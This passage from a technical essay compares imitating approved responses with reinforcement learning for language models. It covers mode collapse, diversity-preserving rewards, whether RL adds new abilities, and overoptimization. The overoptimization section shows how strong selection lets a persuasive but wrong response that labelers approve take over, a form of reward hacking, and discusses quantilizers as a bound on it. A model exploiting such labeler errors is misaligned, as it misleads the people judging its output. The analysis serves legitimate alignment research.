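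Dymetman also calculated which bigram model has the lowest forward KL to the filtered distribution. That model keeps much more variety, but only 39% of its sequences are valid, barely more than the base model's share. A developer who needs valid sequences could reasonably prefer the repetitive model. The forward KL is a better guide to diversity here, but minimizing it doesn't make up for a model too simple for the task.

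The limits of the bigram model explain only part of the collapse. In a bigram model, the first and last tokens are independent given the middle token, so they always match only if the middle token determines both. A bigram model that never makes an error can therefore produce at most three sequences, one for each middle token.

This explains the fall from nine sequences to three, but not the fall from three to one. A mixture of 000, 111 and 222 in the base model's proportions is as valid as 000 alone and closer to the base model. It therefore scores higher on the objective at every beta, but training didn't produce it.

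Dymetman reports a similar failure in a model that can represent the target. When beta is small, strong early pressure towards validity still makes the model collapse onto a few sequences. Starting from a model already trained with a moderate beta substantially reduces this collapse. A developer may be able to keep some diversity by lowering beta in stages, without changing the final target.

### How one correct answer pulls ahead

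*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* describes how training can favour one of two equally good answers. In a simplified model with one adjustable parameter per answer and no KL penalty, the ratio between two answers' probabilities changes at the rate

d/dt ln(p_i / p_j) = p_i × a_i − p_j × a_j,

where a is an answer's reward minus the current average reward. If two answers are both correct, a is the same for both, and the one that is already more likely grows faster.

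Suppose a model gives one correct answer 30% of the time, another 20% of the time, and wrong answers, which we treat as a single outcome, the other 50%. If we follow the equation until only 1% of answers are wrong, the model gives the two correct answers about 82% and 17% of the time. The first goes from 1.5 times as likely as the second to almost five times as likely, even though both always have the same reward.

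The paper also demonstrates this on a grid where two destinations earn the same reward, but 35 paths lead to one and 7 to the other. GRPO found both early in training but ended up going to the one with 35 paths almost every time, even with an entropy bonus.

The paper goes too far in concluding that collapse is inevitable for any model that maximizes expected reward, even when the rewards are equal. If every answer has the same reward, a is zero for all of them, and the average update changes nothing. In the example above, the gap keeps widening, but more and more slowly, and the ratio reaches about 13 when the error rate falls to 0.1%. A KL penalty also does more than delay the collapse in this simplified model, because the optimum for any positive beta keeps equally rewarded answers in the base model's proportions.

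Limited sampling puts rare answers at a further disadvantage. Gai, Zeng and colleagues (2025) point out in *Differential Smoothing Mitigates Sharpening and Improves LLM Reasoning* that training can reward a correct answer only after the model has produced it. If a developer draws 16 samples per prompt, an answer with a probability of 0.5% appears at least once about 8% of the time. In their theoretical model, a correct answer that sampling misses gets the same reward as a wrong one.

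It can take many attempts for a loss of diversity to show. In one comparison by Gai and colleagues, GRPO beat the base model by 9.5 percentage points on the first attempt and was still slightly ahead at 2,048 attempts. By 3,072 it had fallen 1.4 points behind. In the Lean experiment, the base model needed only 16 attempts to catch up. The loss that Gai and colleagues measured would not matter in practice to a developer who never draws thousands of samples.

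### When the target itself is narrow

GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) argue in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* that diversity would suffer even if training were perfect. When beta is small, the KL-regularized optimum turns small differences in reward into enormous differences in probability. They describe beta = 0.001 as a common setting. At that value, if two responses are equally likely under the base model but their rewards differ by 0.1, the higher-reward response becomes about 10^43 times as likely as the other, so the target effectively contains only one of them.

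If two responses have equal rewards, they keep their base-model proportions, whatever beta is. Lowering beta removes wrong answers, but it doesn't make a rare correct answer more likely relative to other correct answers with the same reward.

When both the rewards and the base probabilities differ, the most likely response depends on beta. In the invented example with five responses, using the approval rate as the reward, A is most likely when beta is above 0.218, B when it is between 0.050 and 0.218, and E when it is below 0.050. C is never the most likely because B has a higher base probability and a higher approval rate.

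GX-Chen and colleagues also doubt that the reverse KL is the main problem. Its reputation for seeking a single mode comes from cases where the model is too simple to match its target. A flexible enough model can reach the target by minimizing either KL. They add that a developer who penalizes KL(base model || model) instead of the usual KL(model || base model) isn't training by forward KL towards the filtered distribution. That penalty gives a different target,

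beta × p0(y) / (Λ − r(y)),

where Λ is a constant, larger than the highest reward, that makes the probabilities add up to 1. It too keeps equally rewarded answers in the base model's proportions.

Others agree with Kruszewski and colleagues. In *The Choice of Divergence*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) consider the divergence a neglected cause of falling pass@k. According to Dymetman, they improved both pass@1 and pass@k by replacing the reverse KL. *Beyond Mode Collapse* argues that the reverse KL reinforces the first good solution training finds, and proposes a method that approximates the forward KL instead.

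### Two meanings of diversity

Much of this disagreement is about what counts as diversity. Suppose the base model gives one correct answer 50% of the time, a different correct answer 0.5% of the time, and wrong answers otherwise. Conditioning on correctness gives the first answer 99% of the time and the second 1%. For Kruszewski and colleagues, this preserves all the base model's diversity, since the two correct answers keep their original proportions relative to each other. GX-Chen and colleagues would call the target collapsed, because they count a distribution as multimodal only if every high-reward answer has a high probability.

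Both descriptions are accurate. A developer with a proof checker and enough computing power to draw about 300 samples has a 95% chance of finding the second answer. A user who asks once will almost certainly get the first. Conditioning keeps the diversity that the base model already has, but neither it nor the KL-regularized optimum was meant to cover all good answers equally.

An imbalanced target doesn't explain all of the lost diversity, though. In one experiment, GX-Chen and colleagues asked Qwen2.5-3B, a small language model, to pick 1 or 2 at random and gave both numbers the same reward. With an ordinary KL penalty, all but one of the runs ended up producing a single number. Most settled on 1, which strengthened the base model's preference for 1. Others settled on 2, which reversed that preference and missed the target, since the target always gives 1 a higher probability than 2.

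### Raising the probability of rare answers

A developer who wants to cover the good answers equally can build that into the reward. GX-Chen and colleagues first choose a threshold for what counts as good. Of the good responses, they take the one that the base model gives most often, z, as an anchor. Every good response y then gets the reward

r(z) + beta × ( ln p0(z) − ln p0(y) ).

Rarer responses get a higher reward, with the increase exactly large enough to cancel their low base probability. In the 100-to-1 case, with beta = 0.1 and an original reward of 1 for both answers, the rare answer's reward rises to 1.46, and the target gives the two answers equal probability. In the experiment with 1 and 2, many runs trained this way produced both numbers about equally often and followed the required format as reliably as ordinary runs.

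Gai and colleagues use a closely related method. They subtract γ × ln p from the reward for a correct answer, where p is the base model's probability in their theory and the current model's in practice. If γ is half of beta, the theoretical target reduces a 100 to 1 ratio between the probabilities of two correct answers to 10 to 1. If γ equals beta, the ratio becomes 1 to 1, as with the anchor. They do the opposite for wrong answers, since variety among errors has no value. In the comparison described above, their model stayed ahead of the base model up to 8,192 attempts.

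*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* instead divides each answer's reward by how often the answer appears in the current batch. This cancels the advantage that common answers have, so the target gives each answer a probability proportional to its reward. The researchers tested the method on HypoSpace, a benchmark where each problem has a known list of valid answers, and measured what share of those answers a trained model could produce.

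| Task | GRPO | GRPO with scaled rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Find causal graphs that fit the data | 16.0% | 43.9% |
| Find 3D structures that fit a view from above | 31.6% | 90.0% |
| Find logical rules that fit observations | 9.5% | 60.7% |

These gains are large, but the method is sensitive to its settings. On the first task, increasing the number of samples per prompt from 16 to 32 cut the share from 43.9% to 25.6%.

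All of these methods depend on reliable verdicts. The table applies two of the methods to the invented example, with beta = 0.1 and the approval rate as the reward. For the anchored rewards, a response counts as good if labelers approve it at least 70% of the time.

| Response | Conditioned on approval | KL-regularized optimum | With anchored rewards | Proportional to reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
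| A: adequate | 57.4% | 20.7% | 10.1% | 19.0% |
| B: good | 30.6% | 61.1% | 29.9% | 25.4% |
| C: excellent but unusual | 5.4% | 4.5% | 29.9% | 22.2% |
| D: bad | 4.8% | 0.1% | under 0.1% | 3.2% |
| E: persuasive but wrong | 1.8% | 13.7% | 29.9% | 30.2% |
| Average true quality | 5.6 | 5.7 | 5.3 | 4.8 |

Anchoring finally gives C a substantial share, but it does the same for E, which labelers also approve. If labelers weren't fooled by E and approved it only 5% of the time, the anchored target's average quality would be 7.6, compared with 6.6 for the ordinary optimum. Equal coverage is therefore a good aim when a proof checker supplies the verdicts, but riskier when people do.

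A target proportional to reward has a further problem with free text, because it ignores the base model. If the example had a thousand bad responses instead of one, each with a 10% approval rate, together they would get 97% of the probability. The method is better suited to problems with few possible outcomes and no reward for bad ones.

Both research groups also tested their methods on designing drug molecules, where the aim is to find many different candidates with a limited number of evaluations. At the lower of their two quality thresholds, GX-Chen and colleagues' method found about 4% more high-scoring molecules than REINVENT, a standard reinforcement learning method, on each of two tasks. Dividing by frequency appeared to bring much larger gains. On one task, that method found 1,478 molecules in 5,000 evaluations, while REINVENT found about one. But REINVENT found its first hundred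 molecules within about 1,400 evaluations when GX-Chen and colleagues tested it on a task with the same name and quality threshold. The two set-ups may differ, but the larger gap is probably due more to a weak baseline than to the new method.

Developers can also change the reference model used in the KL penalty. *SAGE* keeps the penalty, because removing it can let a model exploit flaws in the reward, but reshapes the reference distribution to encourage less common lines of reasoning where several seem plausible.

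### Open-ended writing

Diversity is harder to measure when there is no list of correct answers. GX-Chen and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B, another small model, on real users' requests using scores from a reward model. They tested it on prompts that allow many answers. In the table, answers count as distinct if they differ in substance, and higher numbers in every column mean more diversity.

| Training | Distinct answers | Variety of meaning | Variety of wording |
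|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 4.01 | .220 | .413 |
| GRPO | 3.96 | .193 | .497 |
| Anchored rewards, reverse KL penalty | 4.14 | .186 | .543 |
| Anchored rewards, forward KL penalty | 4.62 | .193 | .568 |

After GRPO, the model's answers were more similar in meaning but more varied in wording. The number of distinct answers hardly changed relative to its standard error of about 0.25. Whether reinforcement learning reduced diversity here therefore depends on the measure.

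Anchored rewards with a forward KL penalty produced the most distinct answers and the highest score from a second reward model not used in training. But neither version restored the base model's variety of meaning. Some of that variety may not be worth restoring, since off-topic answers also add to it.

### When less variety is better

Gai and colleagues tested how the value of diversity depends on the task. They counted the correct solutions to typical problems, then measured how pass@8 changed when they added an entropy bonus to GRPO. In Countdown, players combine a few given numbers into an expression that equals a target. Countdown-3 is a variant.

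| Task | Correct solutions per problem | Change in pass@8 |
|---|---|---|
| Knights and Knaves (logic puzzles) | 1.5 | −9.0% |
| Mathematics | 3.7 | −6.0% |
| Countdown-3 | 6.5 | +1.0% |
| Countdown | 15.7 | +3.4% |

When a problem has few correct solutions, most of the extra variety consists of errors. Penalizing entropy improved results on the mathematics problems but worsened them on Countdown. Four tasks are too few to establish a general rule, but the explanation is plausible.

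Low diversity is also harmless when the user sees only one answer and any correct answer will do. In the Lean experiment, GRPO was right 70% of the time on a single attempt, compared with 62% for alpha = 0.25. GRPO would therefore be better for someone who could check only one proof, though alpha = 0.25 would be better for someone who could check 256 automatically. For a writing assistant that offers several drafts, a lack of variety is a defect even if every draft is good.

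A developer who is unsure how people will use a model has some reason to keep variety, because narrowing a diverse model's output later, for example with best-of-N sampling, is easier than widening a narrow model's output. Raising the sampling temperature can widen the output by making unlikely tokens more likely, but Gai and colleagues note that this often makes the first attempt less accurate.

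## Does imitation limit how good the model can get

Trained systems can outdo every human demonstrator. *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026) reports that in October 2026 OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, an open problem about how hard it is to find approximate solutions to optimization problems. No person had a proof for the system to copy. We can't tell from the proof which training target made it possible, since developers often combine imitation with reinforcement learning. Imitation may be limited by how well labelers write answers, how well they judge them, and what the base model can generate.

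### Three ceilings

A model that imitates labelers' own answers is limited by what the labelers can write. If no labeler can prove a theorem, no demonstration will contain a proof of it. Training on approved responses removes this limit, because the model writes the responses and the labelers only judge them.

The labelers' skill as judges limits reward maximization as much as it limits imitation. In the invented example, labelers approve E, the persuasive but wrong response, more often than C, the excellent one, so the targets for both methods favour E over C more than the base model does. A proof checker doesn't make this mistake, which is one reason so much research on this question uses mathematics and code.

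The most direct limit on imitating approved responses is the set of responses the base model can already give. Conditioning only reweights those responses, so it can't add one the base model never gives, and a very rare one stays very rare. Suppose the base model could also give a sixth response, F, that is perfect and always approved but appears only once in a million samples. After one exact round of conditioning, F appears about twice in a million.

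The exact KL-regularized optimum gives nonzero probability to exactly the same responses as the base model. With the approval rate as the reward and beta = 0.1, F appears about 23 times in a million. At beta = 0.01, F's probability rises to 1.5%, and E accounts for nearly all the rest. F becomes the most likely response only when beta falls below about 0.0054. The pure reward maximizer always gives F, however rare F was in the base model, but a developer still has to find F during training.

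If labelers' verdict on each response is fixed and they approve a share A of the base model's responses to a prompt, a model that gives only approved responses to that prompt must diverge from the base model by at least −ln A nats. (A nat is the unit of KL divergence when the logarithms are natural.) The developer also needs to sample about 1/A responses from the base model for each approved example.

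| Share approved (A) | KL divergence from base model | Samples per approved example | Chance of any approved example in 16 samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 0.7 | 2 | over 99.9% |
| 1 in 10 | 2.3 | 10 | 81% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 6.9 | 1,000 | 1.6% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 13.8 | 1,000,000 | 0.002% |

As approved responses get rarer, the KL divergence grows slowly, but the number of samples needed to find one grows rapidly. A target can therefore be close in KL divergence and still take too many samples to reach in practice.

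Reinforcement learning has the same difficulty, since it also learns from samples. GRPO gives each answer a score of

(reward − group average) / group standard deviation.

If every answer in the group fails, every reward equals the average, so every score is zero. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, point out that the model then learns nothing from the hardest problems, even though it could learn the most from them.

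These calculations treat each prompt separately, but a network uses the same parameters for all of them. Suppose a problem takes 20 steps and the base model gets each step right half the time. It solves the whole problem about once in a million attempts. If training on shorter problems raised its accuracy to 95% per step, it would solve the long one 36% of the time, even if nobody had ever sampled a correct solution to it. Imitation and reinforcement learning can both benefit from this kind of generalization.

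### How imitators beat their sources

An imitator can do better than the people it copies by averaging out their individual errors. In *Transcendence* (2024), Edwin Zhang and colleagues trained models to predict moves in online chess games between players rated below a fixed maximum. The models with maximums of 1,000 and 1,300 reached ratings of about 1,500, but only at a low sampling temperature, which makes a model nearly always play the move to which it assigns the highest probability.

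Suppose players find the best move 40% of the time and otherwise make many different mistakes. A model that imitates them perfectly also finds it 40% of the time, but the best move is still the most common one, so at a low temperature the model always plays it. The effect is like a majority vote among the players, so it fails if most of them make the same mistake. A model trained on players rated up to 1,500 did not surpass them, which the researchers attribute to less variety in the data.

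Strictly speaking, the chess models beat their sources by departing slightly from imitation. A low temperature also favours common outputs, which aren't always good. In the invented example, A makes up 57.4% of the approval-conditioned distribution, so lowering the temperature far enough would produce A every time and reduce the average quality from 5.6 to 5.

A model can also outperform its source through selection, as the block-stacking robot does when it imitates only its own successes. Repeating the process can improve the model further, because each round starts from a better model, and answers that were once too rare to sample can become common enough to appear. But even perfect filtering would take 180 rounds to make F the most likely response, and a developer who drew 100,000 samples in the first round would have a 90% chance of not seeing F at all.

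### Imitating someone who is still learning

Steven Byrnes argued in 2026 that imitation can't teach a model how to keep learning. He uses "continual learning" to mean acquiring new ways of thinking that build on earlier ones, as someone does over 20 years in a new career, and not just keeping track of new facts. Byrnes doubts that any system of notes could give a 15-year-old the same expertise without those years of learning.

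He imagines a network that watches another program learn to play Breakout, an Atari game. The learner starts with random moves and improves over a million steps by adjusting its weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. The imitator learns to predict the learner's moves, and then its developers freeze its weights. He asks whether the imitator would go on improving for another 10 million moves, as the learner would.

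Byrnes thinks a real network trained to imitate a learner would not keep learning as the learner does. The network can only do what its fixed weights allow, and Byrnes thinks it can't reproduce millions of weight updates that build on one another. An ideal imitator that could search through all possible programs would find the learner's algorithm and run it.

One reply is that a language model can write notes and read them back, so it can do far more steps of reasoning than fit into a single pass through the network. Reinforcement learning might also teach it to write explanations that suit its own way of processing text. Byrnes answers with another thought experiment, in which a model trained only on text with no trace of linear algebra is given a linear algebra textbook. The model would have to make sense of the subject afresh for every token it wrote, and its own notes wouldn't help because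 it couldn't understand them any better than the textbook.

There is little direct evidence on whether imitation limits how good a model can get. One commenter trained a small network to imitate an algorithm that learns which of several slot machines pays best. The network saw 50 steps of learning during training and kept learning until step 100. Another commenter cited a published chart in which an imitator seemed to improve on the reinforcement learning agent it had copied. Byrnes pointed out that the imitator had probably also trained on the agent's later, better play, and the commenter agreed. An imitator that quickly picks up a winning strategy may have learned that strategy from its teacher without learning how to find new ones.

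Another objection matters more for the choice between imitation and reward. Several commenters said that frozen weights are the obstacle to further learning, however the model was trained. Byrnes himself extends his claim to models trained with reinforcement learning. If he is right, a reward maximizer is no better than an imitator at learning after training. A developer who keeps sampling, filtering and retraining does change the weights, and Byrnes counts this as a real learning algorithm. He doubts that language models could teach themselves useful new concepts this way, but that is a separate claim, and he offers less argument for it.

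Part of Byrnes's support for that claim is also out of date. He wrote that mathematicians seemed to agree that language models had not produced useful new conceptual frames. According to Aaronson's post, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the Unique Games Conjecture for years, said the AI proof introduces a completely new construction. One construction is much less than the new fields of science Byrnes has in mind, but it is hard to describe as a rearrangement of known ideas.

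### Early comparisons of trained models

OpenAI used both kinds of training on its early GPT-3 models. It trained text-davinci-002 with FeedME, which fine-tuned the model on people's demonstrations and on model samples that labelers rated 7 out of 7. It trained text-davinci-003 using PPO with a reward model. Many people compared the two models, but OpenAI released few details of their training, so outsiders can't tell how much of any difference came from the change of method.

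Korbak and colleagues ran a more controlled comparison in 2023, pretraining small models of 124 million parameters on 3.3 billion tokens of text. They wanted the models to avoid offensive language, personal information or badly formatted Python code, depending on the task. They compared ordinary pretraining, conditional training, discarding low-scoring documents, lowering the probability of bad passages, and two reinforcement learning methods that give high-scoring passages more weight.

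Conditional training reduced undesirable output up to tenfold and largely preserved performance on standard tests of ability. For offensive language and code, it produced the least undesirable output and the greatest similarity to GPT-3, which the researchers used as a rough measure of general ability. For personal information, no other method beat it on both measures. Unlike discarding bad documents, conditional training lets the model learn facts and grammar from them without learning to write like them.

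The reinforcement learning methods in this experiment trained the model on a fixed collection of text instead of its own samples, so the experiment can't show whether conditional training would have beaten RLHF.

Abadal Lloret, Dhuliawala and colleagues (2024) made that comparison more directly in *Towards Aligning Language Models with Textual Feedback*. They repeatedly sampled responses from a model, labelled them from "Excellent" to "Horrible" according to a reward model's scores, and trained the model to predict each response from its label. On Reddit posts, GPT-4 preferred their model's summaries half the time over those from a model trained with PPO, although their model's summaries were about a third shorter.

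They used fewer training prompts than PPO (19,000 compared with 116,000) but not fewer samples, because they drew 96 responses to each prompt, about 1.8 million in all, and trained on 10 of every 96. When they replaced the fixed labels with free-form comments from GPT-3.5, the model did no better than the one they had started with.

They also report 62% less toxic language than PPO, but this comparison is weaker because they took the PPO result from earlier papers, which had used an earlier version of the same toxicity classifier. When they rescored another older model with the current version, its toxicity score fell from 0.196 to 0.148. The change in classifier therefore probably accounts for some of the improvement over PPO.

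### Filtering against reinforcement learning

The most useful comparison for this question comes from Xiong and colleagues, who trained two models on mathematics problems with known answers. In each round, they sampled four answers to each of 1,024 problems. RAFT is their version of repeated rejection-sampling fine-tuning, and RAFT++ adds PPO's corrections for outdated samples. Reinforce, the basic policy gradient method, gives correct answers a reward of 1 and incorrect ones a reward of −1. The table shows average accuracy on three sets of test problems.

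| Training | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 23.6% | 13.1% |
| RAFT | 52.3% | 25.9% |
| RAFT++ | 56.1% | 27.6% |
| Reinforce | 53.9% | 24.2% |
| PPO | 52.5% | 26.9% |
| GRPO | 56.3% | 28.4% |
| Reinforce without all-correct and all-wrong problems | 56.4% | 28.5% |

Imitating correct answers with RAFT++ about doubled the accuracy of both models, and GRPO beat it by only 0.2 points on one model and 0.8 on the other. The small gap is not very surprising, because with fixed verdicts both methods reward the same set of correct answers. The result might not hold for human approval rates, where repeated filtering changes the target.

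The rejected answers did affect training. RAFT++ learned faster than GRPO for about the first 100 rounds, then slowed down, and GRPO overtook it. The entropy of the RAFT++ model's output had fallen much faster, so the model was trying fewer approaches. Loosening the limit on how much an update can raise a token's probability kept entropy higher and improved RAFT++.

Training on rejected answers can preserve variety because lowering the probability of a wrong answer spreads that probability across the other answers. Raising the probability of a correct answer instead takes probability from all the others, including correct answers that weren't in the sample.

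But training on some rejected answers does harm. Reinforce improved most when Xiong and colleagues removed problems on which all four of the model's answers were wrong. They conclude that GRPO works well mainly because it ignores such problems, and that dividing by the standard deviation adds little. This explanation seems incomplete. Subtracting the group's average reward also cancels the updates from those problems, yet a version of Reinforce that subtracted this average did not earn more reward.

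### Does reinforcement learning add new abilities?

If filtering does almost as well as reinforcement learning, reinforcement learning may also just select from what the base model can already do. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, argue that current methods do this. They compared models before and after training on mathematics, code and visual problems. The trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the base models overtook them with enough attempts. On Minerva, a set of mathematics and science problems, a 32-billion-parameter base model led by about 9 points at 128 attempts.

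Yue and colleagues also found that a base model could solve nearly all the problems its trained version solved on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition. The base model gave the trained model's solutions a fairly high probability, though this check covered only two problems. To rule out lucky guesses, the researchers read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest school-level problems that the models could solve. The base model had at least one valid solution for 24 of its 25 problems, and the trained model for 23 of its 25.

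They then measured how close training came to making full use of the base model's existing abilities. A model that did this perfectly would solve on its first attempt every problem that the base model solves within 256 attempts. All six reinforcement learning algorithms they tested fell more than 40 points short. The base model's limits were not yet the main obstacle for these models, because training had achieved less than half of the improvement possible within those limits.

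Imitating a stronger model did raise the limit. A model fine-tuned on solutions by DeepSeek-R1, a much more capable reasoning model, outperformed its base model at every number of attempts per problem. The limit set by a base model therefore applies to training on its own filtered answers, not to imitation in general.

*The Invisible Leash* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) extended the comparison to as many as 16,384 attempts per problem. It included ProRL, a series of models trained for an unusually long time with methods meant to keep them exploring. Of 3,404 problems, the second ProRL model and its base model solved the same 2,388. The ProRL model solved 48 that the base model did not, but missed 175 that the base model solved.

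Chance inflates these counts. Suppose two models each solve a problem once in 8,192 attempts on average. If each gets 8,192 attempts, there is a 23% chance that only the first succeeds and the same chance that only the second does. This affects gains and losses alike, so it can't easily explain why the losses are larger.

Guessing is a more serious problem. Answers to AIME problems are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a program that guessed at random would almost certainly be right at least once in 8,192 tries. With that many tries, the base model solved 93.3% of the AIME 2024 problems and the first ProRL model solved 83.3%. The difference is three problems out of 30, which the base model may have solved by luck. The results on code are more convincing because a guess is very unlikely to pass a full set of tests.

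Wu and colleagues also compared reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning on the same base model and dataset. On Minerva, reinforcement learning scored higher with one attempt (40.8% vs. 36.0%), but fine-tuning scored higher with 256 attempts (66.9% vs. 55.2%). However, DeepSeek-R1 generated the worked solutions in that dataset, so this is another case of learning from a stronger model.

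### Evidence for abilities beyond the base model

The dispute is partly about what counts as a new ability. Wu and colleagues note that a language model gives every possible text some probability, so strictly speaking no training method adds a solution that wasn't there. The practical question is whether training can make a solution common when it was previously too rare to find. On a hard graph-colouring task, ProRL raised single-attempt accuracy from 12% to 96%. The base model reached 100% only with 2,048 attempts, so someone who can't check that many answers would reasonably call the improvement a new ability.

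Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025) report a clearer case in *RL Grokking Recipe*. They turned Manufactoria, an old puzzle game about sorting robots, into a programming task with a new syntax. On one family of puzzles, a 4-billion-parameter model failed all 128 attempts at each of 100 test problems, which suggests a success rate below about 1 in 4,000. After reinforcement learning, the model solved all 100 problems.

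Ordinary reinforcement learning didn't achieve this, because there was no success to reward. The researchers first gave partial credit for each test a program passed. Partial credit alone soon stopped helping, while fewer than 1 in 10,000 programs passed every test. They then switched to rewarding only complete solutions. The success rate stayed under 1% for about 450 steps, then suddenly climbed to nearly 100%.

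Scores have an advantage over simple verdicts because they can give partial credit, but a developer can use partial credit without maximizing reward. RAFT, for example, keeps the highest-scoring responses to each prompt, so it could keep the best failed programs when none succeeds. This experiment doesn't show whether imitating those programs would also have led to a full solution.

However, models trained on related tasks in the same study could handle harder versions and new combinations of what they had learned, but did poorly when a problem called for a different kind of solution. *OMEGA* (2025) found much the same for mathematics, where accuracy stayed near zero on most problems that required a new strategy, and models trained on two separate skills usually couldn't combine them. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) suggests that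 the choice of training problems partly explains these failures. Training on individual skills was not always enough for models to solve problems that combined them, while training on the combined problems also improved the individual skills.

Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026), in *Select and Improve*, controlled which strategies a model knew before reinforcement learning began. They invented an arithmetic with 11 numbers whose names were scrambled, so the model couldn't rely on ordinary arithmetic. Some problems asked for the result of a series of operations, which is easiest to find by working forwards. Others gave the result and asked for the starting number, which is easiest to find by working backwards.

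Researchers fine-tuned copies of a small model on worked solutions to problems of two to five steps, then trained them with reinforcement learning on problems of six to nine steps. Copies that had seen only forward solutions levelled off at about 60% accuracy, and those that had seen only backward solutions at about 50%. Copies that had seen a random mixture of both reached at least 95% because they learned which strategy suited which problem. None of the copies developed a strategy it hadn't already seen.

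Reinforcement learning made the models better at carrying out a strategy they knew, provided the new problems were harder than those in the worked solutions. This let them solve longer problems, as in the example with 20 steps, but the demonstrations determined which methods they could use. Imitating correct answers should also teach a model to choose the right strategy, since the wrong one fails more often.

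### A few decisive words

If reinforcement learning mostly redirects existing abilities, small changes to the base model's output might reproduce its effect. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, tested this on 120 AIME problems with a 4-billion-parameter base model and a copy trained with GRPO. They had the base model write each solution, but substituted the trained model's token wherever the two models' most likely next tokens differed, which was at about 4% of positions.

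| Method | Correct on one attempt |
|---|---|
| Base model | 10.0% |
| Base model, made to begin with "Alright" | 13.2% |
| Base model, with its own preferred token where the two models disagree | 14.7% |
| Base model, with the trained model's token where they disagree | 18.4% |
| Trained model | 19.3% |

The borrowed tokens recovered 90.5% of the gain from training. The trained model usually begins with the word "Alright", which by itself recovered about a third of the gain. The base model could evidently produce most of a correct solution once something guided it toward one.

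However, these solutions averaged 6,217 tokens, so four percent means about 250 borrowed tokens in each, and every one influenced what the base model wrote next. The control in the third row, which also began with "Alright", shows that decisiveness alone isn't enough, and that the trained model also made better choices. The researchers also tried to reproduce the gain by sharpening the base model's distribution to favour its most probable solutions, but found no consistent improvement on these problems.

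Mixing the trained model with the base model preserved more of the base model's range. With 256 attempts, the mixture solved 67.5% of the problems, compared with 61.4% for the trained model alone. Because the mixture has to run both models at every step, it is more useful for understanding training than for answering questions.

Cai and colleagues tried to raise the limit on a model's ability by combining imitation with reinforcement learning. They gave a model 256 attempts at each training problem to find out which ones it could barely solve and which it couldn't solve at all. They chose ten of each, fine-tuned the model on a teacher's solutions to those 20 problems, and then trained it with GRPO. They did this three times, measuring the model's abilities again before each round.

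Combining imitation of a teacher's solutions with reinforcement learning raised the share of test problems solved within 256 attempts by an average of 9.8 percentage points across five starting models. Ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5 points. Reward maximization alone can't explain the improvement, because the teacher's solutions came from outside the base model. Imitation gave the model examples of success it was unlikely to find by itself, and reinforcement learning then had successful attempts to reward.

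## Which target better resists overoptimization

Selection strong enough to bring out a model's rarest good answers also brings out its rarest mistakes, if labelers approve them. E is such a mistake in the invented example. Conditioning on approval rarely produces E, while maximizing reward always does. Filtering n times gives a distribution proportional to p0 × s^n, which moves from the first result toward the second as n grows. How strongly a developer selects may therefore matter more than which method they use.

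### How quality rises and falls

| n | Labelers approve | Share of E | Average true quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 52% | 1.0% | 4.76 |
| 1 | 65% | 1.8% | 5.59 |
| 4 | 72% | 5.0% | 5.98 |
| 10 | 81% | 18.9% | 5.55 |
| 20 | 89% | 60.3% | 2.78 |
| 40 | 95% | 98.0% | 0.14 |

Approval rises all the way down the table. Quality peaks at 6.00 when n is 5 and is below the base model's from n = 14 onward.

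The slope of the quality curve has a simple form:

d/dn (average quality) = Cov(quality, ln s),

where the covariance is over the responses that the current model gives. Quality improves as long as labelers tend to approve the better of those responses. At first they do. A quarter of the base model's responses are D, which is bad and which labelers usually reject, and they also prefer B to the merely adequate A. The correlation between approval rate and quality is 0.86.

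By n = 10, D has vanished and B makes up two thirds of the responses. Most of the remaining variation in quality is between E and everything else, and labelers like E best. The correlation is now −0.63, even though the labelers' preferences are the same, because they are judging a different mix of responses.

The fall depends on E. If labelers approved E only 5% of the time, quality would climb to about 7 and stay there.

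### How much harm conditioning can add

Conditioning on approval comes with a guarantee that holds however badly labelers err. Let H be any set of harmful responses, and let A be the overall approval rate, .5225 in the example. The approval-conditioned distribution gives H a total probability of Σ p0 × s / A, summed over the responses in H. No approval rate exceeds 1, so

P(H | approved) ≤ p0(H) / A.

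Conditioning makes harmful responses at most 1/A times as likely as before, or 1.91 times in the example. The probability of E could rise from 1% to at most 1.91%, but it rises to 1.82% because labelers reject E one time in twenty. If every response has a harm score of zero or more, conditioning also multiplies the average score by at most 1/A.

Repeated filtering loosens the guarantee. After n rounds, the factor is 1 divided by the share of base responses that n labelers would all approve. After ten rounds the factor is 32, so E, which starts at 1%, could reach 32% (it reaches 19%). After forty rounds the factor is about 760, so the guarantee no longer limits a response that starts at 1%.

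Even after one round, the guarantee only compares the new model with the base model. If a quarter of the base model's responses were harmful, almost half of the approved ones could be. The guarantee is also weak against rare but immense harms. Suppose one response in a million does damage that a developer values at 10 million dollars. The base model then does 10 dollars of damage per response on average, and conditioning could raise that to 19. The guarantee is therefore of little use to a developer who already finds the base model's average damage unacceptable.

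The factor also compounds if labelers approve each step of a longer task separately. With ten steps and an approval rate of .5225 at each, the factor is 1.91 to the tenth power, or about 660. A harmful plan that the base model would carry out once in a million attempts could then occur once in 1,500 attempts. If labelers judged only the finished work and approved the same share of it, the factor would be only 1.91.

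### Quantilizers

*New paper*, an announcement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), describes Jessica Taylor's proposal for a quantilizer, which has the same kind of guarantee. A quantilizer samples at random from the top fraction q of a base distribution, ranked by a score. It makes no response more than 1/q times as likely as it was in the base distribution, so a 0.1-quantilizer causes at most ten times the base distribution's average harm. At q = 1 it imitates the base distribution, and as q approaches 0 it becomes a maximizer restricted to responses that the base distribution contains.

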